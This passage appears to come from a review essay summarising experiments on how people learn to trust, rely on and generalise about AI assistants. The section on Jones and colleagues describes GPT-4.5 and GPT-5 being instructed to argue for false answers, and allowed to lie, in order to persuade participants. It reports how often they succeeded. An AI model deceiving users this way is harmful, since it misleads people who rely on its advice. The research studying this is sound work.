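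Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. Users have little else to go on at first, and learning about each task separately would be slow. Projection works well if an AI's mistakes are like people's, and some are. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem can make both people and language models answer wrongly. Both could tell when soup would get warmer, but did badly when the soup was on the table and would get colder. The ChatGPT 3.5 model in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment is long out of date, and a current assistant would get nearly all of the school problems right. Their experiment is still good evidence of what people assume, but the particular mismatch it found has probably gone.

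### Giving an AI all of the work or none of it

If ability is a single quantity, an AI that beats people at one task should beat them at the others too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects completely (*λ* = 1) would never settle on using the AI for some tasks and people for the rest, even when that is the best arrangement.

The experiment tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People got 78% of the grade-school set right and 23% of the high-school set, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants first practiced on 60 problems, where they chose a person or the AI for each one and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then assigned ten problems from each set to a person or the AI for a larger reward. Unlike a trust rating, this final choice shows whether they had learned where the AI was worse than people.

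The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. One group saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. The other group saw a "black box", with instructions that avoided comparing it to a person.

| Final choice | Expected right out of 20 | Morgan group | Black-box group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for high-school problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
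| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| AI for nothing, or for grade-school problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

More than half of each group found the best arrangement, so most people can't have been projecting completely. People who mistakenly gave the AI everything lost only 1.2 right answers out of 20. By the end, people in the Morgan group who expected the AI to do well on one set still tended to expect it to do well on the other. In the black-box group, the two beliefs were no longer related, which fits the theory that a less human presentation reduces projection.

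The percentages come from the second sample, which had only 117 people. In the first, with 309 people, the black-box group was also less likely to give the AI everything, but it was no more likely to choose the best arrangement. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which set was harder for people, so they told the second sample which problems were grade-school and which were high-school level. That explanation is plausible, but the improvement in learning appeared only after they changed the experiment. The black box also lowered people's expectations at the start, although this didn't account for the drop in the share who gave the AI everything.

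### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

People may also assume that questions that seem alike to them are alike to the assistant. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to an answer from a collection that staff have checked. It sometimes picks a good answer to a different question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake.

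Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three useful and then two useless. Half saw mistakes that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable misunderstandings. The other half saw mistakes just as useless but less reasonable. In the second group, the drop in Dewey's estimated accuracy was 80% larger and the drop in trust 75% larger.

At the end, participants could also choose a link either to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles, and 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose Dewey, against 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks 1.3% used it, against 3.3%, though these were only about six and 15 people. The experiment measured trust and reliance, but didn't test whether parents could tell which questions Dewey would misunderstand. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so its real accuracy can't explain why one trusted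 it less.

### Predicting what an AI will choose

A related kind of projection concerns an AI's choices where there is no right answer. In a January 2025 laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people made nine economic decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and then predicted what GPT-4o would decide on a user's behalf.

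Out of 100 tokens, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32, but it gave away 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, a pattern that He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. In eight of the problems, the prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from people's average choice to GPT-4o's. In the ninth, a gamble, participants expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they had, but it bet much less. Participants who gave away more also expected GPT-4o to give away more, which the researchers call self-projection. Participants with more experience of AI tools didn't predict noticeably better.

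Their theoretical model includes a case much like the calculus example. Suppose a user's own quick guess at the best decision is typically off by 10, and the user believes the AI's error is only a fifth of its true size. If the AI is off by 55, the user believes it is off by 11 and sticks with the guess. If its developers then cut the error to 45, the user believes it is off by 9, hands over the decision and ends up off by 45 instead of 10. As with Model 2, the better AI leaves the user worse off because the user now gives it work that it can't do well enough.

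### When mistakes on easy tasks matter less

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, seeing more failures lowered people's bids to use the tool, but whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams changed the bids by only about a cent. A larger difference would be expected if people project human difficulty onto AI, because failures on easy tasks should then put them off more than failures on hard ones.

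This is weaker evidence against projection than it looks. The margin of error is about two cents either way, so the true difference could be as large as the effect of two extra failures. Participants also rated how useful they expected AI to be for them, before and after the task, and failures on simple diagrams had a significantly worse effect on these ratings than failures on complex ones. After five failures, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid clearly less if they had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams than if they had seen it fail on complex ones. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. One possible explanation is that people who follow AI more closely were less surprised.

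To explain the overall result, Anthis and colleagues separate two properties of an AI's frontier, the limits of what it can do. Alignment is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and clarity is how certain the user feels about where it lies. A calculator, unlike a person, is superb at arithmetic and incapable of conversation, but people expect this and rely on it without hesitation. An unexpected frontier can also become clear through experience or because its pattern is easy to spot. Failures on the simplest diagrams are odd but easy to spot, so they may have done little more damage than failures on the most complex ones.

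The distinction may also explain why the other experiments came out differently. In the two sets of mathematics problems, the AI's strengths didn't follow human difficulty, but the labels and the 60 rounds of practice made the pattern fairly clear, and most people found it. Parents saw only two failures from Dewey and no pattern in them, so they had to judge the failures by whether a sensible person might have made the same mistakes. A mismatch with expectations may do the most harm when users can't see a pattern to replace those expectations.

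However, users can be certain about a tool's abilities and still be wrong, as the user of Model 2 was on 30 questions out of 100. Bids also don't measure certainty well. Someone who thinks the tool has an even chance of earning them 50 cents should bid 25 cents no matter how sure they are of that estimate, unless they dislike risk. A better test would ask people which diagrams they expect the tool to get right and how sure they are, then compare their answers with what it does.

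## Whether beliefs carry over from one task to another

People usually have some experience with an AI assistant before they try it on a new task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether beliefs from earlier tasks carry over to new ones. The study measured how accurate people believed an assistant was and how much they relied on it. Because the researchers set the assistant's accuracy themselves, the experiment also gives some evidence on whether people learned where it failed.

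### Three tasks with one assistant

The 240 participants, all US adults, did three tasks in random order with the same simulated assistant: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering everyday questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

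For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even when they had answered the question themselves. After that, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. Nobody should have relied on it for grammar, since guessing gets half of those yes-or-no questions right.

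### How far one answer should move a belief

To judge whether people learned at a sensible speed, Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who starts from a Beta prior, a standard way of describing a belief about a success rate. The prior has a mean, *m*, which is the share of right answers the person expects. It also has a strength, *n*₀, which is the number of earlier answers that would justify holding the belief so firmly. Let *f* be 1 if the assistant's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Answer number *t* then changes the belief by

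(*f* − *m*) ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*)

where *m* is the belief just before that answer.

Suppose someone expects 70% of the answers to be right and holds that belief with a strength of 10. If the first answer is wrong, the ideal change is (0 − 0.70) ÷ 11, or about −0.06, which lowers the belief to 0.64. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but at only 0.52 times the ideal rate, so a typical participant's belief would have fallen to about 0.67.

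The researchers couldn't observe the strength of a belief directly, so before each task they asked people what they would believe if the next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. For an ideal learner, the two replies differ by 1 ÷ (*n*₀ + 1), where *n*₀ is the strength of the belief. A person who says 73% and 64% therefore has a strength of about 10.

The rate of 0.52 thus compares how far people moved with how far their own replies implied they would. Biswas and colleagues interpret it as conservatism, the tendency to give new evidence too little weight, which psychologists have known about since the 1960s. But people may have overestimated how much one answer would sway them. Careless replies would also make the estimated strengths less accurate, which could push the measured rate below 1. Only 3,430 belief changes passed the strictest checks on these replies,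 though looser checks gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49.

Over ten questions, slow learning leaves a large error. Take someone who starts each task at 70% with a strength of 10.

| | Real accuracy | Ideal learner's belief after ten answers | Belief at 0.52 times the ideal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Pictures | 90% | 80% | 75% |

The real gap between the tasks is 60 points, but the slower learner estimates it at about 15. Even the ideal learner estimates only 30, so much of the error comes from having just ten answers to learn from.

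### What people took to the next task

People whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. In a simpler regression, the figure was just over 4. The task itself made little difference to where people started. After the researchers adjusted for earlier beliefs and a few personal traits, average starting beliefs about grammar, travel and pictures were within three points of one another. People evidently didn't foresee that the assistant would be three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar.

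Some of this apparent carryover may come from differences between people. Someone optimistic about AI will tend to have a high opinion of the assistant both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if the first task had no influence on the second. An analysis in the paper's appendix removes such stable differences by comparing each participant only with themselves. This reduces the estimate from 3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the new estimate is probably too low, because the analysis has only two observations per person, and someone who happens to start the second task with a high belief will also tend to end it with one.

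The random order of the tasks allows a better test, because personality can't explain why one person did pictures first and another did grammar. People started a task about 0.9 points higher for each 10 points by which the assistant had been more accurate on the previous one. Someone who had just done the picture questions would therefore start about 5 points above someone who had just done grammar. This is good evidence that carryover is real, and it fits the main estimate fairly well. If people finished those two tasks about 15 points apart, as in the table, carrying over a third of the difference would give 5 points.

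### Whether carryover is a mistake

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational choice, so that someone starting an unrelated task ignores how the assistant did on the last one. That is correct only if performance on one task is no evidence about performance on another, and users have little reason to assume this. An assistant that keeps failing at grammar may be poor at other tasks too.

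How much a user should carry over from one task to another depends on how closely they think the two abilities go together. In the simplest model, the abilities follow a normal distribution with the same average and spread, and have a correlation of *r*. Whatever a user learns about the first task should then move their expectation for the second by *r* times as much. A user who expected 60% on both tasks, and now expects 80% on the first, should expect 66% on the second if *r* is 0.3, and 60% only if *r* is zero. Carrying over 3 points in 10 is therefore rational for a user who thinks the correlation is 0.3, which seems a modest assumption about two abilities of the same assistant.

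An earlier model of trust in robots includes this kind of reasoning. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) had 32 people watch a robot succeed or fail at two household tasks of one kind, such as picking up objects, and then rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted it to do other tasks. Trust in another task of the same kind differed from trust in the task they had seen by only 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 for a different kind of task, such as moving around a room. What participants saw still changed their trust in the different kind of task, but by less. In a parallel experiment with a simulated self-driving car, trust after a success also carried over better to easier manoeuvres than to harder ones.

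One of the models that Soh and colleagues built to explain these ratings describes a rational learner. It places similar tasks close together, and a success or failure on one task changes beliefs about another in proportion to exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between them. This is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 for tasks one unit apart and 0.02 for tasks two units apart, so a complete reset of beliefs would be rational only for tasks that are very far apart. The models predicted how much people would trust the robot on unfamiliar tasks better than earlier models that gave each person a single level of trust in it. Because the robot's successes and failures were staged, the study could measure how trust spread between tasks but not whether it spread to the right ones.

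Biswas and colleagues' design also made carryover look worse than it would in many real situations. Every participant saw accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90%, once each, so accuracy on the next task averaged 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. A participant who knew this would have lowered their expectations after a good task and raised them after a bad one. Participants weren't told, so it was reasonable for them to start a little higher after a good task, even though the design made that guess usually wrong.

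### From belief to delegation

Carryover matters in practice because participants acted on their beliefs. They were more likely to hand a question to the assistant if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in themselves. According to the regression results, if a group were split evenly between delegating and answering alone, believing the assistant to be 20 points more accurate would raise the share who delegate to about 59%, while 20 more points of self-confidence would lower it to about 42%.

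The part of a belief that carries over has a much smaller effect. Someone who finishes one task 20 points more impressed than another person starts the next about 6 points higher, which would raise the share who delegate from 50% to 53%. New evidence from the second task then slowly starts to replace the old belief. An early mistake could still do harm if the task has serious consequences.

Stated beliefs didn't fully explain how much people relied on the assistant. Among people who gave it the same chance of being right, the odds of delegating were about twice as high for travel as for grammar, and about three times as high for pictures. People may have learned where to rely on it better than their ratings suggest. They may also have felt more able to judge a sentence than to plan a trip.

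The experiment can't separate these explanations because each accuracy level was tied to one task, with the assistant always bad at grammar and good at pictures. Biswas and colleagues wanted each person to experience several accuracy levels, but they could still have varied which task got which level. For example, one participant's assistant could have answered 90% of the grammar questions and 30% of the picture questions correctly, and another's the reverse.

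Participants who knew more about AI began more optimistic, by about 2.3 points for each extra point on an AI literacy questionnaire. General willingness to trust automation had a larger effect, about 7 points for each point on a five-point scale. The more literate participants weren't necessarily naive, since they may have had good experiences with real assistants, but there was no sign that their knowledge helped them expect the failures on grammar.

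### Expecting one general ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) also examined beliefs across topics, and compared AI with people. In the experiment, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either "an AI system" or another person. Two thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of real people, so performance couldn't explain any difference in how participants judged the two.

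| Topic | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| History of art | 77% | 29% |
| Video games | 73% | 52% |
| Cities | 71% | 31% |
| Mathematics | 90% | 63% |

Participants who saw no scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback brought the estimates closer to the truth, mostly within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people.

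Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to test whether participants thought of the AI as having one ability or several. Test designers use this method to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The expected score rises with *a* − *d*, where *a* is ability and *d* is difficulty. They applied the method to participants' estimates of the AI's scores, so *a* became the ability participants believed the AI to have. One version of the model gave the AI a single *a*, and another gave it a separate *a* for each topic.

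The version with four abilities was better at predicting estimates that the researchers had held back, giving them a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the version with a single ability and 8% for a blind guess among the 13 possible scores. Participants therefore distinguished between topics. But the four abilities were much more closely correlated in judgements of AI than in judgements of people, even among participants who had seen the scores. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

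The correlations have the same weakness as the main result on carryover. They describe differences between participants, so they would be high if some people rated AI well on everything and others rated it badly on everything, even if nobody believed that a failure at art predicts a failure at mathematics.

The changes in estimates over time are better evidence. After the first round, participants with the less accurate AI lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four topics, although their first estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too low. Bad results on art and cities seem to have lowered their estimates for the other two topics as well. By the final round, participants had learned roughly how accurate the AI was overall but only partly where it failed, and their estimates for each topic were still too close to its overall average.

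The same accuracy figures show why carryover is sometimes useful. An AI that got 29% on art got 31% on cities, and one that got 77% on art got 71% on cities. A user who had seen only the art questions would have been right to expect a similar score on cities but wrong to expect one on mathematics. However, the researchers had used different language models for different topics to match the human results, so participants were attributing a general ability to what was actually a combination of three or four models.

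### When one system's failure counts against others

People carry beliefs from one system to another, as well as between tasks with a single assistant. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form a single impression of the pair. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but how often participants agreed with each aid showed that they still treated the aids largely as one system. That experiment measured reliance, so the problem affects how people use the aids as well as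 what they say about their trust.

Newer work extends this to unrelated algorithms. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) gave people several prediction tasks with help from different algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a failure lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which then affects their view of the next algorithm. Moral judgements may spread similarly. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) examines how one AI's immoral act affects people's view of AIs as a group.

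The largest set of experiments comparing algorithms with people is in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read that either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's care hours. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes with disability benefits in Kentucky. They thought mistakes were more likely from the algorithm, with an average rating of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the person. A related study found a similar gap among people who worked or had trained in technology, so unfamiliarity with algorithms is unlikely to be the main reason.

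Longoni and colleagues argue that people think algorithms resemble one another more than humans do. To test this, they told some participants that different states use algorithms built by different contractors, and that these algorithms have very little in common. Without this note, participants rated the second algorithm's chance of error at 5.3 and the second person's at 4.4. With it, the ratings were 4.6 and 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The note strongly implied that participants should not generalize, so some may have just followed the hint. These studies also measured participants' judgements and intentions after they read a short text, not their use of any system.

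Users can sensibly generalize from one system to another for the same reason they can from one task to another. Two apps built on the same language model may well share its weak spots, even if their names differ.

### Whether separate specialists would limit carryover

If people generalize because systems seem alike, presenting one assistant as several specialists might keep a failure in one field from affecting trust in another, but making the specialists look different may not be enough. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which participants worked with four drones. One drone's failures lowered trust in the others even when the drones had different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

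Lopez and colleagues varied the assistants' names and voices instead. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the design used one assistant for the whole house, and the other half used four, each with its own name, voice and room. The automation worked perfectly at first, then became only 60% reliable in one room. With one assistant, trust changed for every room, but with four, it fell only for the unreliable room.

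The effect appeared in trust but not in reliance. Participants reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room, whether they had one assistant or four. Those with one assistant therefore relied on it selectively, even though their trust ratings had changed more broadly. Setting the lights by hand was easy, and participants learned after each round whether the automation had worked, so they had little need to judge the automation in one room by its performance in another.

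No published experiment appears to have tested the idea by comparing a general AI assistant with separate specialists for different kinds of task. The four voices had separate rooms but the same job, and nobody described them as experts. A direct test could give all participants the same scripted answers, from either one assistant or three named specialists, and vary which tasks get the more accurate answers. It would then compare the two groups' starting beliefs and delegation on the next task.

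Presenting an AI as separate specialists could also do harm if the specialists share one underlying model. With the less accurate trivia AI, a user who had separate art and mathematics specialists would have been less likely to underrate the mathematics specialist because of the art specialist's mistakes. But a user who moved from the art specialist to a cities specialist would no longer have taken the mistakes about art as a warning, and the AI was almost equally bad at both subjects.

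## Learning with and without being told the right answer

In the Marvin game and in the three-task study of belief carryover, participants could soon tell whether the AI's answers were right. People who ask an assistant for advice often can't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that show how much learning depends on this ground-truth feedback. The experiments mainly measured reliance but also included questions about trust.

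### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants began by answering 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.) The researchers wanted hard questions, and participants got 49% right.

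They then discussed five of these questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers instructed it to argue for whichever answer they had assigned, and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. An accurate assistant argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an inaccurate one in none. For each participant, the researchers picked four questions that the person had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. Whatever its record, the assistant agreed with the participant on two of the questions and disagreed on the other two.

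In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed, so anyone who ended up with its answer had changed their mind. Some people would have switched anyway. The researchers put the chance of a random switch at (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is the participant's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For someone who is 20% confident, that chance is 40%.

### What people learned from feedback

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Over the first four conversations, the accurate assistant's success rate in disagreements rose from 80% to 95%. The mixed assistant's fell from 77% to 54%, and the inaccurate assistant's fell from 56% to 35%.

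The gap in the first conversation can't come from the assistant's track record, because there wasn't one yet. The accurate assistant disagreed only with people who were wrong, and the inaccurate one only with people who were right, so the accurate one had better arguments. The later changes are the evidence of learning, but each of those percentages is based on only about 20 people.

On the last question, which the participant had been unsure about, the accurate assistant persuaded 95% of people, the mixed one 80% and the inaccurate one 61%. That 61% is well above chance, about 40%, even though these participants had just seen the assistant get all four answers wrong.

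This is more reasonable than it sounds. Someone who starts at 70% with a strength of 10, as in the earlier example of belief updating, should still expect 7 ÷ 14, or 50%, after four errors. If their own answer was only a guess, they would lose nothing by switching. People also tend to update more slowly than this. But participants' trust ratings moved a good deal. On a seven-point scale, they rated the inaccurate assistant's reliability at 2.5 and the accurate one's at 4.1.

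### How much to trust, but not where

In every group, the assistant was right about the last question about half the time, regardless of its record. The assistant with the perfect record was wrong on that question for 24 participants, and it persuaded 96% of them. It persuaded no larger a share when it was right. These participants had learned how much to trust the assistant overall, but not when to trust it. Across all three groups, participants' accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

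However, the experiment had no pattern of errors for participants to learn. In the Marvin game, errors followed visible features such as size and shape, while here only the participant's own doubt set the last question apart from the earlier ones. To catch the error, participants had to find a fault in an argument on a subject they knew little about. The 96% therefore shows that a good record makes people less vigilant, but not that they would have missed a pattern if there had been one.

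Other evidence suggests that people make poor use of such information even when they have it. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Each adviser gave an estimate and a confidence level, and participants saw the correct direction after every trial. Two advisers were as accurate as the participant on average. One was usually right when its confidence was high and wrong when it was low, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. A user who knew this should follow the first adviser closely when its confidence was high and much less when it was low, and should ignore the second adviser's confidence.

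Participants adjusted to the advisers' overall qualities, which generally improved their accuracy. But they didn't consistently use what they knew about an adviser to vary their decisions from trial to trial. Zonca and colleagues call this a "global-to-local deficit". It persisted in a second experiment that described each adviser's qualities to participants, so not knowing those qualities can't fully explain it. Participants also gave their own judgements too much weight, which hurt their performance most with the best advisers.

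### What happened without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the first experiment with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and made it much harder for the assistant to persuade them on the last question. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question, which was the one each participant had most confidently answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Half of the participants had conversations with the assistant, while the others saw only a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons.

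The table shows how often the assistant changed people's minds on the last question.

| Participant's view of the last question | Advice | Feedback | After an accurate record | After an inaccurate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
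| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's track record had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was in any of the comparisons, even when one assistant had been wrong four times in a row and the other had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). The assistant changed far fewer minds when people were sure of their answers, but it still talked more than four in ten of them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

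In the Experiment 3 conversations, the assistant misled about the same share of people with feedback (44%) as without it (43%), averaged over the accurate and inaccurate records. But feedback raised the share misled by the accurate assistant from 38% to 67% and cut the share misled by the inaccurate one by more than half. With at least 39 people in each group, the increase is unlikely to be chance. Learning that the assistant was reliable left people more exposed to its one error. In ordinary use, an assistant with a good record would usually be right the next time too, so this kind of learning should help more often than it hurts.

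The design also made it extremely hard to learn without feedback. Every participant agreed with the assistant on two questions and disagreed on two, and felt sure about all four. Only the quality of the arguments could help them tell a perfectly accurate assistant from a very inaccurate one.

The arguments gave people some indication of whether the assistant was right. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which had no feedback, the assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. There was no such difference when it gave only bare hints. Combining the AI conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that being right gave the assistant an advantage of about 17 percentage points against people who were 90% confident, but only one point against people who were 50% confident. Participants' ratings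 of their own expertise in physics, logic or probability didn't predict who would resist, but a liking for effortful thinking weakly did.

Yet the people who had resisted false arguments were no warier of the same assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Experiment 2 gives this some support. People without feedback rated the inaccurate assistant's errors as more frequent than the accurate one's (4.0 out of 7 compared with 3.0), but this slight difference in belief didn't affect how much they relied on the assistant. Bauhs and Cooke had found much the same with an advice-giving program in 1994.

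### Conversations and bare hints

Conversations changed more minds than hints did, 42% compared with 17% on the last question of Experiment 3. There is only weak evidence that conversations also teach people more about an adviser, even though they reveal how the adviser reasons. With feedback, a good record raised the odds of persuasion about eightfold in conversations and about fivefold for hints, but the difference could be due to chance. A secondary measure, based on changes in confidence, only just showed a larger effect of the record in conversations.

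The simplest explanation is that feedback taught people whether an answer was more or less likely to be right when the assistant chose it, and the assistant's arguments then made that answer more persuasive. This explanation doesn't require any special rapport. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", while people in the conversations were told about an adviser. That label may account for some of the hint's weakness.

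### Human and AI advisers

Experiment 4 used US adults recruited online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Some participants were instead advised by another participant, who had the same instructions as GPT-5 to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback, and advisers had either an accurate or a mixed record. People were generally sure of their answer to the last question, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time.

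| Adviser | Changed people's minds after an accurate record | After a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

The AI's record clearly mattered, while the human advisers' record made no detectable difference. People noticed that accurate human advisers made fewer mistakes, but didn't rate them as more reliable. This may be because the humans often gave bad reasons for correct answers, which seems to earn an adviser less credit. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". The human advisers were strangers who knew no more than the participants did, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would treat a human expert.

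Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Of those with the AI, 94% guessed correctly, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. Those with a human adviser were split almost evenly between guessing human and guessing AI, and the ones who thought they had an AI were persuaded about as often as the others. In this setting, believing that the adviser was an AI doesn't appear to have had much effect on persuasion.

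Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) similarly found that people form opinions of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. But Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4 supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. The fairest baseline is people's first disagreement with the mixed AI, which was right or wrong at random. They followed its advice 74% of the time. Reliance rose 16 points from that baseline after a good record and fell 19 after a mixed one. Trust started so high that it had little room to rise, which makes it harder to tell whether it falls more easily than it rises.

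### An assistant under orders to persuade

Most of an ordinary assistant's errors are unintentional, whereas this one was instructed to defend its errors. It was also instructed never to change its position, so it had little scope to say that it didn't know, which would have been a useful warning. People might find accidental errors easier to spot, or harder if the assistant argues for them just as it does for the truth.

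OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models. In 8.1% of the Experiment 3 conversations, GPT-4.5 broke its instructions and abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend. On one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, it did so more than half the time. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed the puzzles that caused the most trouble. If newer models are better at defending a false answer when told to, these experiments may understate how persuasive those models can be.

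The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one US university. Experiment 4 had a broader sample but no group without feedback. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer. Participants also had only four conversations in one sitting, whereas even rare or faint clues could add up over months of use. The results are strong evidence that people don't detect a bad adviser quickly without feedback, but weaker evidence that they never would.

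### When people can spot a poor adviser on their own

In earlier experiments with simpler kinds of advice, people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which held more. Four virtual advisers then gave their opinions, about 100 times each. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The more accurate advisers influenced people's final answers more, even among the half of participants who got no feedback on individual trials.

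The likely explanation is that people used agreement as a substitute for feedback. If a user is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a two-option question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

So the difference in how often two advisers agree with the user is (2*a* − 1) times the difference in their accuracy. The two differences are equal if the user is always right, but the difference in agreement shrinks to zero if the user is guessing. The formula explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

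| Task | User right alone | Advisers right | Advisers agree with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting dots | 71% | 80% and 60% | 63% and 54% |
| Dating historical events | 59% | 80% and 59% | 55% and 52% |
| The four record-building questions in Jones and colleagues | 50% | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |

In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), people chose between two advisers after trying both. Without feedback, they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time in the dots task, after 60 trials with each. In the dates task, after 15 trials with each, they chose it 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. With feedback, this rose to 67%.

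Learning from agreement alone is slow. By the formula, a person would need roughly 260 trials with each adviser to tell them apart with any certainty in the dots task, and about 1,300 in the dates task. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people speed this up by giving more weight to agreement when they feel sure. Someone who is right 90% of the time when confident would see a gap of 16 points on those decisions, and would need only about 65 of them. This works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. It wasn't in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

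The form of the answer also affects whether people can spot a bad adviser without being told the right answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people for the dates of historical events, and their advisers gave a year and a range. Someone who knows only that the US Constitution dates from the late 1700s can tell that an adviser who says 1450 is unreliable. A choice between two options rarely exposes a bad adviser this way. An essay or a long explanation might expose an unreliable assistant, if the user knows enough to recognise an obvious error.

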